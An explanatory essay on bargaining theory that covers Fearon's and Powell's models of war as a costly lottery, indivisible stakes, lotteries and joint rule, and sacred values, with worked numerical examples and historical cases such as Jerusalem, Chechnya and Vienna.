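# Conflicts with No Mutually Acceptable Bargain Under Incompatible Terminal Values

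## When two parties have a bargain available and when they do not

Bargaining theory studies how parties with conflicting interests reach agreements and why they sometimes fail to. It took its modern form in mid-twentieth-century economics and is now also used to study strikes, lawsuits and wars. These conflicts nearly always use up something the parties could have shared. A strike loses wages and output, a lawsuit runs up legal fees, and a war kills people and wrecks the land being fought over. So there is usually some agreement that would leave all the parties better off than fighting would.

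Two parties have no mutually acceptable bargain when every possible agreement would leave at least one of them no better off than it expects to be without an agreement. This can happen because of what the parties ultimately want, even if they understand each other perfectly and would keep their word. The problem arises for people and states, and it may arise for an AI system that acts on behalf of a person, company or state (its principal).

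### Wants, and what happens without a deal

A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental value is something it wants only as a means. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates the difference with someone who wants to give their sister penicillin. They want her to have the injection only because it will probably cure her pneumonia, and if they came to believe that penicillin would kill her, they would fight just as hard to keep it away. Their wish for her to live does not depend on a further purpose.

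People use the word "want" both for things they value as a means and for things they value for their own sake, and they lose track of the difference when they argue. Two people arguing over a gun ban may both want less crime and disagree about whether a ban would reduce it, in which case evidence could in principle settle the argument. If one of them also values freedom for its own sake, evidence about crime will not be enough. The difference also affects bargaining, because someone who wants a thing as a means will often accept a substitute that does the same job, while someone who wants it for its own sake may not.

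Theorists work out what a party will accept by assigning each outcome a utility, a number that is higher for outcomes the party prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. In Yudkowsky's example, the sister's survival has utility 1 and her death utility 0. Her probability of survival is 0.9 with the drug and 0.3 without it, so the sibling gives the injection because it has an expected utility of 0.9, compared with 0.3 for withholding it.

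The scale of a person's utilities is arbitrary, because multiplying them all by a positive number, or adding a constant to them all, leaves them describing the same preferences (Nash 1950, *The Bargaining Problem*). Therefore, if two parties each have a utility of 0.5 for an outcome, that does not show that they care about it equally.

The disagreement outcome is what each party gets if they reach no agreement, such as leaving a shop without buying anything or the expected result of fighting a war. Nash gave this outcome a utility of zero for both parties and measured every possible bargain as a gain over it. He then restricted the theory to cases in which both could gain, and Roth (1977) kept this restriction in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*. Both therefore assumed that acceptable bargains existed and studied which one to choose.

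A party's reservation value, or reservation point, is the worst agreement it would still accept instead of the disagreement outcome. The parties' reservation values together determine the zone of agreement, which is the set of agreements that every party prefers to having none. Harvard's Program on Negotiation, in its guide to the *reservation point*, describes a job candidate who will work for $70,000 a year or more and an employer who will pay at most $75,000, so the zone is $70,000 to $75,000. If the candidate then receives a rival offer of $78,000, and salary is all that matters, the candidate's minimum rises above the employer's maximum and the zone is empty, though neither side has become less reasonable. Rowe, in *More Terms in Negotiation*, calls this a negative bargaining range, where there will be no settlement unless someone's reservation point changes.

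When a hiring negotiation fails, the candidate takes the other job and the employer interviews someone else, so neither is badly hurt. An empty bargaining zone is more puzzling when the alternative to agreement is a fight that hurts both sides.

### The costly lottery

A common explanation for why rational leaders go to war is that each side expects to gain more than it loses. Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that this explains why a leader might prefer war to the status quo, but not why both sides would prefer it to every deal they could have made. To make that comparison, Fearon modeled war as a lottery that both sides must give something up to enter. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, expressed the same idea with only two quantities.

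Two parties, A and B, dispute a prize of value 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p and B wins with probability 1 − p. The fight destroys a fraction d of the prize, so the winner gets 1 − d and the loser gets nothing. A's expected utility from fighting is p(1 − d) and B's is (1 − p)(1 − d), which sum to 1 − d.

Now suppose someone proposes a division that gives A a share x and leaves B with 1 − x. A accepts any x of at least p(1 − d). B accepts as long as 1 − x is at least (1 − p)(1 − d), which means that A's share can be at most 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). Multiplied out, that upper limit is p(1 − d) + d. The zone of agreement therefore stretches from p(1 − d) to p(1 − d) + d, and its width is exactly d, the fraction that fighting would have destroyed. (At either end one party is merely indifferent; anywhere between, both strictly prefer the deal.)

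If A wins a fight with probability p = 0.6 and fighting destroys a share d = 0.2 of the prize, A expects 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the prize from a fight and B expects 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. A will therefore accept 0.48 or more, and B will let A have up to 0.68. Both prefer an even split to fighting, but A would rather fight than accept 0.45, and B would rather fight than let A have 0.70.

| A's chance of winning (p) | Fraction destroyed (d) | A expects from a fight | B expects from a fight | Shares for A that both accept |
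|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.48 to 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.72 to 0.92 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.588 | 0.392 | 0.588 to 0.608 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 exactly, and nobody gains |

A change in military strength shifts the zone of bargains both parties would accept but doesn't change its width. If A grows stronger, it demands more, but B's prospects in a fight worsen by the same amount, so B will concede more. The width depends only on how destructive the fight would be.

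Powell concludes from this that however large a concession B must make to keep A from attacking, B does better by making it than by fighting. Suppose A now holds only 0.3 of the territory and is ready to attack because it expects 0.48 from a fight. B can prevent the attack by raising A's share to 0.48, which leaves B with 0.52, against 0.32 from fighting. The difference is 0.2, which is d again, and all of it goes to B because B offered the minimum A would accept. B's gain over fighting is the same if A starts with 0.05, although B then has to give up far more. If A could make a final demand instead, it would ask for 0.68 and get the whole 0.2 itself. The model is therefore consistent with a bitter quarrel over where in the zone to settle.

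Fearon's own version subtracts a separate cost of war from each side, c_A and c_B, and leaves the prize intact. The zone then runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. In his illustration, two people bargain over $100, and each can pay $20 to go to war with an even chance of winning it all. War is worth $30 to each, so in whole dollars, any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off than war.

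The costs in this version are relative to the value of the stake, which matters when the dispute is about terminal values. If p is 0.6 and both costs are 0.2, the zone runs from 0.4 to 0.8. If A then comes to care ten times as much about the prize while the losses in lives and money stay the same, A's relative cost of war falls to 0.02, and the least A will accept rises from 0.4 to 0.58. If B becomes equally fervent, the most B will concede drops from 0.8 to 0.62. The zone is now a tenth of its old width, so small errors or mishaps could make the parties miss it, but no further finite increase in fervour will close it. In Powell's version fervour makes no difference, because the fight damages the thing both sides want.

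The result also holds when a fight has no single winner. MIT's lecture slides *Applications* (2023) note that p can also stand for the share of the prize a side ends up with, so the same arithmetic covers a war that stops at a ceasefire line. Aversion to risk makes settlement more attractive, because someone who dislikes risk prefers a sure half to an even chance of all or nothing. Fearon finds that two such parties have a zone of agreement even if war destroys nothing. A party that enjoys gambling may turn down every sure share, though Powell replies that it should still prefer the same gamble without the destruction.

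### Opposite wants still leave something to save

In this model, A and B each want the whole prize, and any gain for one in the division is an equal loss for the other. Suppose A wants a valley flooded for a reservoir and B wants it left wild, each as an end in itself, and a campaign of sabotage would spoil a fifth of the valley for both purposes. With p at 0.6, as above, any division that floods between 48 and 68 per cent of the valley is better for both sides than the campaign. Neither has to think better of the other's values to prefer such a division.

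Schelling made the general point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), decades before these models. He treated pure conflict, in which two antagonists' interests are completely opposed, as a special case that would arise in a war of extermination and "otherwise not even in war". Most international conflicts are variable-sum, meaning that the total the parties receive depends on what they do. In the valley, the shares add up to 1 under any settlement and to 0.8 after a fight. Only the choice among settlements is constant-sum, with one side's gain always equal to the other's loss. This mix of common and opposed interests is easy to overlook. In the preface to a later edition, Schelling recalled that John Strachey, a Marxist economist and former British minister, told him the book had done a great deal for his thinking. Strachey had always supposed that the common interests in a conflict were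 separable from the conflict itself.

Differences in what people value can create a bargain. In an example from Nash, Bill and Jack barter their belongings. Jack has a pen worth 10 to Bill and 1 to himself, while Bill has a book worth 4 to Jack and 2 to himself. In the solution, Bill gives Jack the book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for the pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, each measured on his own scale. If they had valued every object identically, no swap could have benefited both.

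### What the result takes for granted

Fearon concluded that the usual picture of deadlock between rational states, with no deal that both would prefer to war, is a mistake under very broad conditions. The conditions are broad if one has ordinary territorial disputes in mind. They look narrower once one allows for terminal values of any kind, because the proof needs all of the following:

- The parties can divide the stake or draw lots for it. A zone from 0.48 to 0.68 is no help if A's share has to be 0 or 1, unless both will accept a costless lottery, an agreed draw with the same odds as the fight.
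- They can trade one good off against another. The model puts territory, money and lives on a single scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists incommensurable goods and infinite value among the main challenges to expected utility theory, and either would upset the calculation. If no loss of life or money weighs anything at all against the stake, the costs in Fearon's version are zero and the zone shrinks to a point.
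- Agreement costs nothing in itself. A share of 0.55 is worth 0.55 to A whether it comes from a treaty or a victory, and A does not count the signing as a betrayal.
- Neither party cares about the other's loss. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, observed that if an opponent's pain "were our greatest delight" and our satisfaction his greatest woe, the two sides would simply go on hurting each other.
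- Fighting costs more than keeping the peace.

The last of these conditions can fail in more than one way. Fearon allows an exception for states that enjoy fighting for its own sake. Powell points out that most formal models of war also leave out the running costs of peace: a state that wants to deter an attack has to keep paying for its army. Suppose that keeping the peace uses up a fraction k of the prize. The parties then have 1 − k to share if they settle and 1 − d between them if they fight, so settling saves only d − k. If d is 0.2 and k is 0.25, settling saves nothing. President Eisenhower had a similar worry in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Powell classifies this case as a commitment problem, and two states that could trust each other to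 disarm would indeed save this money too.

The worked examples have a bargaining zone even though the parties' goals are linear, meaning that each unit of the prize is worth as much as the last.

### When a bargain exists and the parties miss it

Most research on why bargaining fails concerns disputes in which some bargain is acceptable to both parties. The two main explanations in this research do not involve terminal values.

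Private information is what one side knows and the other doesn't, such as the state of its own army or its willingness to fight. Each side has a reason to bluff, so neither can simply believe what the other says. In Fearon's $100 example, two parties who are both sure of winning will each hold out for $80, even though many splits would leave both better off than fighting, given the true probability of victory.

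In a commitment problem, both sides can see a bargain they prefer to fighting, but at least one cannot trust the other to keep it. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than shoot it out. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise of peace.

A thought experiment distinguishes failures caused by missing information or unenforceable promises from cases where no mutually acceptable bargain exists. Suppose both parties knew all the facts and an enforcer made every promise binding. If they could then settle, an acceptable bargain already existed. If some party would still rather fight than accept any terms on offer, no such bargain exists, because of what the parties want or what is available to share.

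Historical cases are harder to classify. Through the 1930s, Britain and France made growing concessions to Germany while unsure how much Hitler wanted. On the private-information account, learning this should have made it easier to settle. Powell notes that British leaders instead became less willing to meet Hitler's aims as they grew surer of them, and that a few days before the war the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East, he could see no way of accommodating him. Powell holds that some agreement is better than war for both sides whenever fighting is costly, so he uses commitment problems to explain wars that private information cannot explain. Yet he also writes that the most Britain would concede, at least over the long run, was less than it would have taken to satisfy Hitler. Read literally, this means that no bargain was acceptable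 to both sides, even with an enforcer.

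## Stakes that cannot be divided

The zone of agreement in the worked example, from 0.48 to 0.68, exists only because A's share can be any number between 0 and 1. If the prize is a throne, either A's candidate sits on it or B's does, so A's share is 1 or 0, and both are outside the zone. The side that loses the throne gets nothing and would rather fight, because the expected value of fighting is 0.48 for A and 0.32 for B.

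A stake is indivisible when one side must hold it whole, or when it loses its value once split. Only one monarch can hold a throne, and final command of an army or a powerful AI system may be just as impossible to share. Other stakes are easy to split but worth little afterwards. Young (1994), in *Dividing the Indivisible*, observes that someone could build a wall topped with barbed wire through the middle of Jerusalem, but that doing so would be close to sacrilege. A stake can also become indivisible in practice when a government or movement announces that it will never accept only part of it.

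Stakes that come in a few large pieces only sometimes prevent a bargain. If a territory consists of two provinces worth 0.6 and 0.4, A can take the larger one and both sides prefer this to fighting. If the provinces are worth 0.7 and 0.3, no division works, because neither side will accept the smaller province. Even B expects 0.32 from a fight. If fighting were slightly more destructive, with d at 0.3 instead of 0.2, B would expect only 0.28 and would accept the smaller province.

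### Money, other issues and taking turns

Fearon accepted that indivisibility could in principle explain a war between rational states, but doubted that it explains many. Most disputes involve several issues, so one side can give way on the throne and gain on a border or a trade treaty. It can also accept a side payment, which is compensation in some other good for conceding the disputed one. If money is worth the same to both sides, A can take the throne and pay B between 0.32 and 0.52 of the throne's value, which leaves both better off than a fight would.

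Governments have traded territory for money. France sold Louisiana to the United States, and Russia sold it Alaska. In 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war, which broke out that year anyway. Fearon thinks nationalism has since made it harder for leaders to trade territory, because their publics object.

Taking turns can also create a middle position. The immediate quarrel behind the Franco-Prussian War was over which prince would become king of Spain, and Fearon remarks that doubtless nobody thought of letting the two candidates alternate. Alternating kings would have broken so many conventions that the plan would have been unworkable at home. Fearon concludes that the obstacle in such cases is usually domestic politics rather than the nature of the issue. But if the people a government represents value having one lawful king for its own sake, their objection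 is part of what that side wants, so tracing the obstacle to domestic politics does not remove it.

Toft (2001) makes a similar complaint in *Indivisible Territory and Ethnic War*. The claim that side payments could always settle the matter doesn't explain why some people take them and others don't. Toft lists the Algerians, North Vietnamese, Bengalis, Palestinians and Chechens as groups that refused such offers. The list is suggestive, but a group may also refuse because the offer is too small or because it doesn't expect the other side to pay.

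### A draw in place of a fight

Powell went further than Fearon and argued that indivisibility cannot eliminate the zone of agreement. A fight over the throne is a lottery worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B, just as it was for a prize they could split. If the two sides instead agree to draw lots with the same odds, nothing is destroyed, so the draw is worth p to A and 1 − p to B. Compared with fighting, A gains pd and B gains (1 − p)d.

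| Outcome, with p = 0.6 and d = 0.2 | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| A takes the throne | 1 | 0 |
| B takes the throne | 0 | 1 |
| They fight | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| They draw lots at 60 to 40 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Any lottery that gives A a chance between 0.48 and 0.68 of winning is better for both sides than fighting, so the odds don't have to match those of the fight exactly. The range is the same as for a prize they can split, so a lottery lets them divide a throne as finely as land.

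Powell's argument covers fights of any complexity. A dispute may run through any number of campaigns, truces and offers, but there is still some overall chance that A gets the prize, some chance that B does, and some expected damage in each case. Both sides would do better with a lottery that gave them the same chances without the damage.

Whoever loses the draw has a reason to fight. If B wins, A gets nothing by keeping its word but expects 0.48 from fighting, and if A wins, B expects 0.32 from fighting. Both sides can foresee this, so agreeing to draw gains them nothing unless someone can hold the loser to the result. An enforcer would need to impose a penalty for breaking the agreement of more than 0.48 on A, or more than 0.32 on B.

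A lottery gives each side an acceptable chance, but the loser would rather fight than accept the result. Dividing land avoids this problem, at least while the balance of strength stays the same. If A holds 0.55 of the territory and B holds 0.45, each has more than it expects from a fight, both before and after they sign.

Powell therefore treats indivisibility as a commitment problem. He compares the draw to arbitration, which firms prefer to an expensive lawsuit as long as the loser can't ignore the award. But states can often ignore a ruling against them. *What's So Important About Territorial Disputes in International Relations?*, by Ghatak, Gold and Prins, describes how China ignored an international tribunal's 2016 ruling that its claims in the South China Sea were unlawful and continued to militarize the Spratly Islands.

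Taking turns needs enforcement too, because whoever goes first may refuse to give the other side its turn. *Stall Wars* (Spaniel, Bils and Judd 2020) suggests how strong that temptation can be. In its model, wars take time, and each side keeps whatever it holds until the war ends. An impatient party that holds most of the disputed good may then fight even if it is certain to lose, because it enjoys the good in the meantime. The Tamil Tigers eventually lost their war against the Sri Lankan government, but for more than two decades they ran their own state, which at its peak had courts and a bank. A side that already occupies the throne when it loses a draw for it has much the same reason to fight.

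The two claimants to the throne would settle if someone could enforce the agreement. Their dispute therefore does not count as a conflict with no mutually acceptable bargain, even though the throne cannot be divided.

### Parties who like to gamble

Parties who like risk may find no division of a prize that they both accept, even if the prize is perfectly divisible. Suppose each party's utility from a share x of the prize is x². Half the prize is then worth only 0.25 to each party, while an even chance of winning the whole prize is worth 0.5.

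Let p be 0.5 and d be 0.2. The winner of a fight gets 0.8 of the prize, which has a utility of 0.64, so fighting has an expected utility of 0.32 for each side. To match that, each side would need a sure share of at least the square root of 0.32, or about 0.57 of the prize. Two such shares add up to more than the whole prize, so no division works. A fair draw for the whole prize has an expected utility of 0.5 for each side, which is better than fighting. Powell's argument therefore applies here too, and so does the enforcement problem, because the loser of the draw could still fight for an expected utility of 0.32.

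This result occurs only if fighting destroys little of the prize or the two sides have a strong taste for gambling. If fighting destroyed more than about 29 per cent of the prize, the same two gamblers would accept an even split. Fearon compares a leader with such preferences to a compulsive gambler who keeps staking the state's survival. He doubts that there have been many such leaders, though he allows that Hitler may have been one.

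### When a draw won't do

The costless lottery rests on assumptions about how the parties reason, what they believe and what they care about.

The argument assumes little about how people reason. Powell calculates expected utilities, but the conclusion follows for anyone who prefers a better prize to a worse one at the same odds. Many people who depart from expected-utility theory in other ways still meet this condition. In prospect theory, for example, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Spaniel and colleagues mention a result by Butler that such reference points can make agreements impossible. Even so, someone who dreads losing the throne should dread it as much in a war as in a random draw, and the throne they could win in the draw would be undamaged.

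The parties must also roughly agree on who would win a fight. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.7. With d at 0.2, A expects 0.64 from a fight and B expects 0.56. These add up to 1.2, but the parties' chances in a lottery can only add up to 1, so no lottery is acceptable to both. Some lottery would be acceptable if their estimates of winning a fight added up to less than 1.25. Fearon holds that fully rational parties with the same information would arrive at the same estimate. If so, the disagreement comes from a lack of information, and better information would resolve it.

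An objection to drawing lots is harder to cure. Say that settling the matter by lot is itself a cost, g_A to A and g_B to B, whoever wins. A draw that gives A a chance q is then worth q − g_A to A and 1 − q − g_B to B. A wants this to exceed 0.48 and B wants it to exceed 0.32. Both can have their way only if g_A and g_B add up to less than 0.2, which is d, the fraction that fighting would destroy. Two sides that each put the indignity of a draw at 0.12 of the throne's value would rather fight. If they also reject side payments and turns, the zone really is empty, and an enforcer is no use because there is no agreement to enforce. (Some people would refuse to gamble with a sacred thing at any odds.)

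Such objections seem to be common. Young imagines two heirs who inherit a valuable painting. Decision theorists sometimes advise heirs to toss a coin, but they seldom do. Young attributes this to envy and regret, since each heir would rather not run a 50 per cent risk of seeing the other get the painting. Young also thinks that indivisible things cause so much conflict because it is hard to allocate them in a way that treats every claimant even-handedly. An heir who believes the painting is rightfully theirs may find a coin toss deeply unfair.

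### Lots, turns and joint rule in practice

The heirs could also take turns with the painting, own it jointly, sell it and split the money, give it to a museum, or let one of them keep it and compensate the other. Young finds that states have used nearly all of these methods.

Lotteries are the rarest. India and Pakistan tossed a coin for some of their common property when they separated in 1947, but not for the border. Fearon cites evidence that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families, and have apparently avoided internal wars this way. Contracts keep coming up, so a family that loses one draw can hope to win a later one, and fighting would put that chance at risk. Nobody can promise later draws to a group that loses a draw for its homeland, so it lacks this reason to accept the result.

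Joint rule has a better record. After the Second World War, Britain, France, the United States and the Soviet Union each ran a sector of Vienna, while a council of all four governed the center, and its members took turns chairing it. Unlike Berlin, Vienna was never divided by a wall, and about a decade later all four powers withdrew on condition that Austria stay permanently non-aligned. In Antarctica, several countries with rival claims agreed in a 1959 treaty, which is still in force, to set those claims aside and use the continent only for science.

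In the 1970s, negotiators at the United Nations had to decide who could mine the ocean floor, which only a few rich countries had the means to do. They adapted a method that children use to share cake, where one cuts and the other chooses. A company that wants to mine must prepare two sites, and an international body acting for developing countries picks one. Young notes that this guarantees those countries at least half the benefit.

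In each of these cases, the parties divided the rights to something without dividing the thing itself. But they mostly wanted it for security, prestige or minerals, and none of the four powers in Vienna regarded the city as its homeland. The cases are therefore weak evidence about disputes in which people want exclusive possession for its own sake.

### Holy places

In *War on Sacred Grounds*, the political scientist Ron Hassner (2025) examines the rival claims of Jews and Muslims in Jerusalem and of Hindus and Muslims at Ayodhya in India. He argues in *holy places*, a summary of his research, that sacred sites, unlike other land, are indivisible because of how believers experience them. Negotiators failed to settle the status of the Temple Mount, which Muslims call Haram al-Sharif, and clashes followed in 2000. The dispute at Ayodhya ended in the destruction of the mosque in 1992.

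The usual remedy is to split up the rights, as in Vienna. Young suggests a similar arrangement for Jerusalem, in which a council of the city's religious and ethnic groups would govern and access to all the holy sites would be guaranteed. Breger (2021) explains why believers might reject such a plan. Many on both sides see sovereignty over the Temple Mount as all or nothing, and some feel that their sacred ground loses its holiness if the other side sets foot on it. For someone who believes this, sharing access would destroy the site's value just as a wall would.

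Hassner finds that people share holy places only at small folk shrines on the margins of religious life, where sharing matters least. Yet he also describes more successful compromises in Jerusalem in 1967 and in Mecca in 1979. From the 1979 hostage crisis in Mecca, Islam's holiest site, he concludes that governments should work with religious authorities, who can interpret the laws on fighting there. The rules of a holy place can therefore be flexible if the right people interpret them, but this flexibility falls far short of getting two faiths to share a site.

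### Homelands and precedents

Toft extends the idea of indivisibility from shrines to whole regions. An ethnic group may feel that its language, faith and identity depend on controlling its homeland, and so treat a demand for part of that land as a threat to its survival. A state may refuse to let the region go because other groups might then demand independence too. Toft expects war when a group insists on full independence and the state regards the land as indivisible.

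On this account, the state's refusal is instrumental. It may fight for a poor region that costs more than it brings in because it fears that other regions would follow. If it were sure that none would, it might well let the region go. Czechoslovakia had only two large ethnic groups, and Toft argues that it split peacefully in 1993 because no third group was waiting to leave.

To test the theory, Toft compared levels of rebellion among more than 200 ethnic groups between 1985 and 1998, on a scale from 0 (no reported rebellion) to 7 (protracted civil war). Groups that formed a majority in the region where they were concentrated averaged 2.78. The average was about 1.2 for groups concentrated in a region where they were a minority, 0.7 for groups scattered across a country and 0.3 for groups living mainly in cities. In a second analysis that considered several factors together, groups that saw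 their region as a homeland scored almost a point higher than those that didn't. Groups in regions with valuable resources scored slightly lower, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that these wars are mainly about wealth.

These results fit the theory but do not show that no bargain was available. As Toft points out, a group that dominates its region is also better placed to raise an army, and it may rebel more for that reason alone. The evidence on precedents is weaker still. Living in a country with three or more concentrated groups had no statistically significant effect on rebellion, but 91 per cent of the groups lived in such countries, leaving few others for comparison. A later study of wars and disputes between states, *Unequal Ground* (2015), found that losing homeland territory makes conflict more likely than losing other land. That could mean that no bargain is acceptable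 to both sides, or only that people value homelands more and will accept greater losses to keep them.

Toft compares Tatarstan and Chechnya, two Russian regions that had been demanding greater independence since 1991. Moscow worried about setting a precedent in both. The Tatars, who were spread across Russia, moderated their demands and signed a treaty in February 1994. The Chechens, a majority in their region, held out for full independence, and Russia sent in troops that December. Moscow was evidently willing to share some powers of government, and the Tatars were willing to accept less than all of them.

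A bargain may exist between two governments even when none exists between the peoples they govern. Toft writes that the state of Israel would negotiate over control of Jerusalem if this made it more secure, but that Orthodox Jews never would. Yugoslavia's government accepted the loss of control over Kosovo in 1999 under threat of destruction by NATO, but Serbs refused to regard it as lost.

### Claims that begin as tactics

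People sometimes call a thing indivisible to gain an advantage in a negotiation. Suppose a territory is easy to divide and the zone runs from 0.48 to 0.68 as before. A insists, falsely, that a part worth 0.66 must stay in one piece and in A's hands. If B believes this, it will give way, since the remaining 0.34 is still better than the 0.32 it expects from a fight. But if B has meanwhile sworn never to give up a part worth 0.45, the two demands add up to 1.11 and can't both be met. The zone hasn't changed, but any agreement within it would require at least one side to go back on its word.

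The political scientist Stacie Goddard argues that indivisibility is a social construct and not inherent in territory, even in Jerusalem, Northern Ireland, Kashmir or Taiwan, in an extract reproduced in Duck of Minerva's *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009). In her book *Indivisible Territory and the Politics of Legitimacy*, she describes how negotiators choose justifications for their claims for tactical reasons, and how some justifications appeal to certain audiences while alienating others. Over time, this can lock each side into a position from which it can't recognize the other's claim as legitimate, without either side intending it. Jerusalem's history is consistent with this. Between 1936 and 1949, Zionists themselves proposed dividing the city, which Israeli politicians later vowed to keep united forever.

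Hassner argues in *The Path to Intractability* that as a territorial dispute ages, the parties come to see the land as more unified, with clearer boundaries, and find it harder to think of a substitute for it.

If one side is only bluffing that a stake can't be divided, the problem is one of information, and the other side could in principle call the bluff. That doesn't work when people have come to believe the claim. Toft sees no practical difference between a thing that is naturally indivisible and one that people have made so, unless somebody can show that such beliefs are easy to change. The anthropologist Sosis quotes this argument in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* and tries to answer it for land. Sosis grants that shrines and sacred objects are generally indivisible because they have definite edges, but argues that a sacred land is more of an idea, which believers can keep whole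 while the territory changes hands.

Sosis also argues that religious claims to land are less fixed than they sound, citing Gaza as an example. By his account, successive Israeli governments from 1972 declared Gaza eternally united with Israel, but Israel transferred its governance to the Palestine Liberation Organization in 1993, then dismantled the settlements there and moved the remaining settlers out in 2005. The example shows that a government can abandon such a claim, but not that the two sides had found terms they both preferred to fighting. In 2021 Hamas fired missiles at Israel from Gaza after seeing images of Israeli soldiers inside the grounds of the al-Aqsa mosque, on the Temple Mount, though Breger adds that it had many other reasons to start a conflict.

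## Sacred values and the refusal to trade

People who hold a sacred value refuse to trade it for other goods. Two claimants to a throne, by contrast, would each give up some of their chance of winning it for enough money or land. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock et al., 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having infinite or transcendental significance, so that its members will not compare it with ordinary goods or trade it for them. Its examples include faith in God, but also racial equality and, for radical libertarians, individual autonomy. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) calls these protected values, meaning that no amount of money can make up for any loss of the thing protected.

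In a routine trade-off, people exchange one ordinary good for another, as when they pay someone to clean their house. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary good, as when someone sells the right to adopt an orphan. A tragic trade-off sets one sacred value against another, as when a hospital with only one liver must choose between two dying children.

Tetlock and colleagues gave 228 people a story about a hospital administrator. In one version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on equipment and salaries. On a scale from 1 to 7, readers' outrage averaged 5.41 when he kept the money for the hospital and 2.45 when he saved the boy. Outrage was also higher when he agonized over the choice (4.48) than when he found it easy (3.23). When he had to choose between two boys who needed the same liver, outrage was instead lower after long thought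 (3.18) than after an easy decision (4.37). The researchers describe the taboo as "To compare is to destroy." Supporters may therefore be angry at a leader who spends a week considering an offer of money for holy ground, even if the leader then refuses it.

### A shrine that outranks everything else

The simplest model of a refusal to trade is lexical priority, a ranking in which any gain in the first good outweighs every gain in the second. Dictionaries order words this way, putting every word that begins with "a" before every word that begins with "b", whatever letters follow. Hanselmann and Tanner propose in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* that sacred values can make decisions easier because people keep them out of trade-offs. That fits someone who checks only which option is best for the sacred value.

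Suppose A and B both rank possession of the same shrine above everything else, including money and lives, and neither will share it or take turns. If they fight, A wins the shrine with probability p. The fight kills people and wastes money but leaves the shrine unharmed. Someone proposes a lottery that would give A the shrine with probability q, without deaths or expense.

A first compares q, its chance of winning the shrine in the draw, with p, its chance in a fight. If q is lower than p, A refuses the draw, however many lives it would save. B's chance is 1 − q in the draw and 1 − p in a fight, so B refuses if q is higher than p. Both sides therefore accept the draw only when q = p. The draw and the fight then offer the same chance of the shrine, so both sides decide by the goods they rank second and prefer the draw because it saves lives and money. With p at 0.6, the zone of agreement is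 the single point 0.6, whereas for the claimants to the throne it ran from 0.48 to 0.68.

When the bargaining zone is a single point, even slight excess optimism leaves no bargain that both sides will accept. If A puts its own chance of winning at 0.61 and B puts A's chance at 0.60, A will take no less than 0.61 and B will concede no more than 0.60. (Pessimism does the opposite. If A thought its chance was 0.58 and B thought it was 0.62, both would accept any draw that gave A a chance between those figures.) The claimants to the throne could settle despite some overconfidence. The two faiths' failure is still one of information, because an outsider who could prove the true odds to them would restore their bargain. However, nobody can measure the odds of a war to the second decimal place.

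Enforcing the draw is harder too. A big enough penalty would stop a disappointed claimant from fighting for the throne, but no fine or prison sentence deters a loser who ranks the shrine above everything. An enforcer would have to guard the shrine well enough that an attack had no chance of succeeding.

The result depends heavily on the details. Suppose the fight has a 5 per cent chance of destroying the shrine, and each side regards a ruined shrine as no better than one in the other's hands. A's chance of getting an intact shrine by fighting is then 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, and B's is 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. Both accept any draw that gives A a chance between 0.57 and 0.62. The zone is as wide as the risk of destruction, for the same reason that it was as wide as d when the fight damaged an ordinary prize.

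The zone is wider still if only A holds the shrine sacred. Suppose B values it at $100 million and fighting would cost B $20 million. B then expects 0.4 × 100 − 20 = $20 million from a fight and would give up its claim for any larger sum. A would hand over all it owns to turn a 60 per cent chance into a certainty, provided it doesn't mind paying for what it believes is already its own. Even if A has no money, both sides prefer a random draw to fighting if the draw gives A between a 60 and an 80 per cent chance of winning the shrine. Two sides with different sacred values can also settle easily. If A cares above all for the shrine and B for the burial ground beside it, each can have what it wants most.

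Suppose that both faiths hold the same shrine sacred and also forbid drawing lots for it. Neither will let the other have the shrine, and neither will draw lots, so no agreement is acceptable to both, even with perfect information and an enforcer. A weak prohibition is enough if it has the same rank as the shrine. A fair draw gives neither side a better chance of getting the shrine than war does, so it offers no gain of that rank to outweigh the objection.

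| Case, with p = 0.6 | Draws that both sides accept (A's chance) |
|---|---|
| A throne that both would trade, in a fight that destroys 0.2 of its value | 0.48 to 0.68 |
| A shrine that both rank first | 0.6 exactly |
| The same, but A estimates its chance at 0.61 and B estimates A's at 0.60 | None |
| The same as the second case, with a 5 per cent risk that fighting destroys the shrine | 0.57 to 0.62 |
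| A shrine that only A ranks first | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| A shrine that both rank first and for which both forbid drawing lots | None |

A war exposes the shrine to chance as much as drawing lots does, so refusing to draw lots looks inconsistent if only the outcome matters. The refusal makes more sense if the value is a rule about what one may do. Baron and Leshner describe protected values in roughly this way. People who hold such a value about forests say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would make no difference to any tree. A believer might likewise accept that a war can be lost, yet refuse to take part in a procedure that might give the shrine away.

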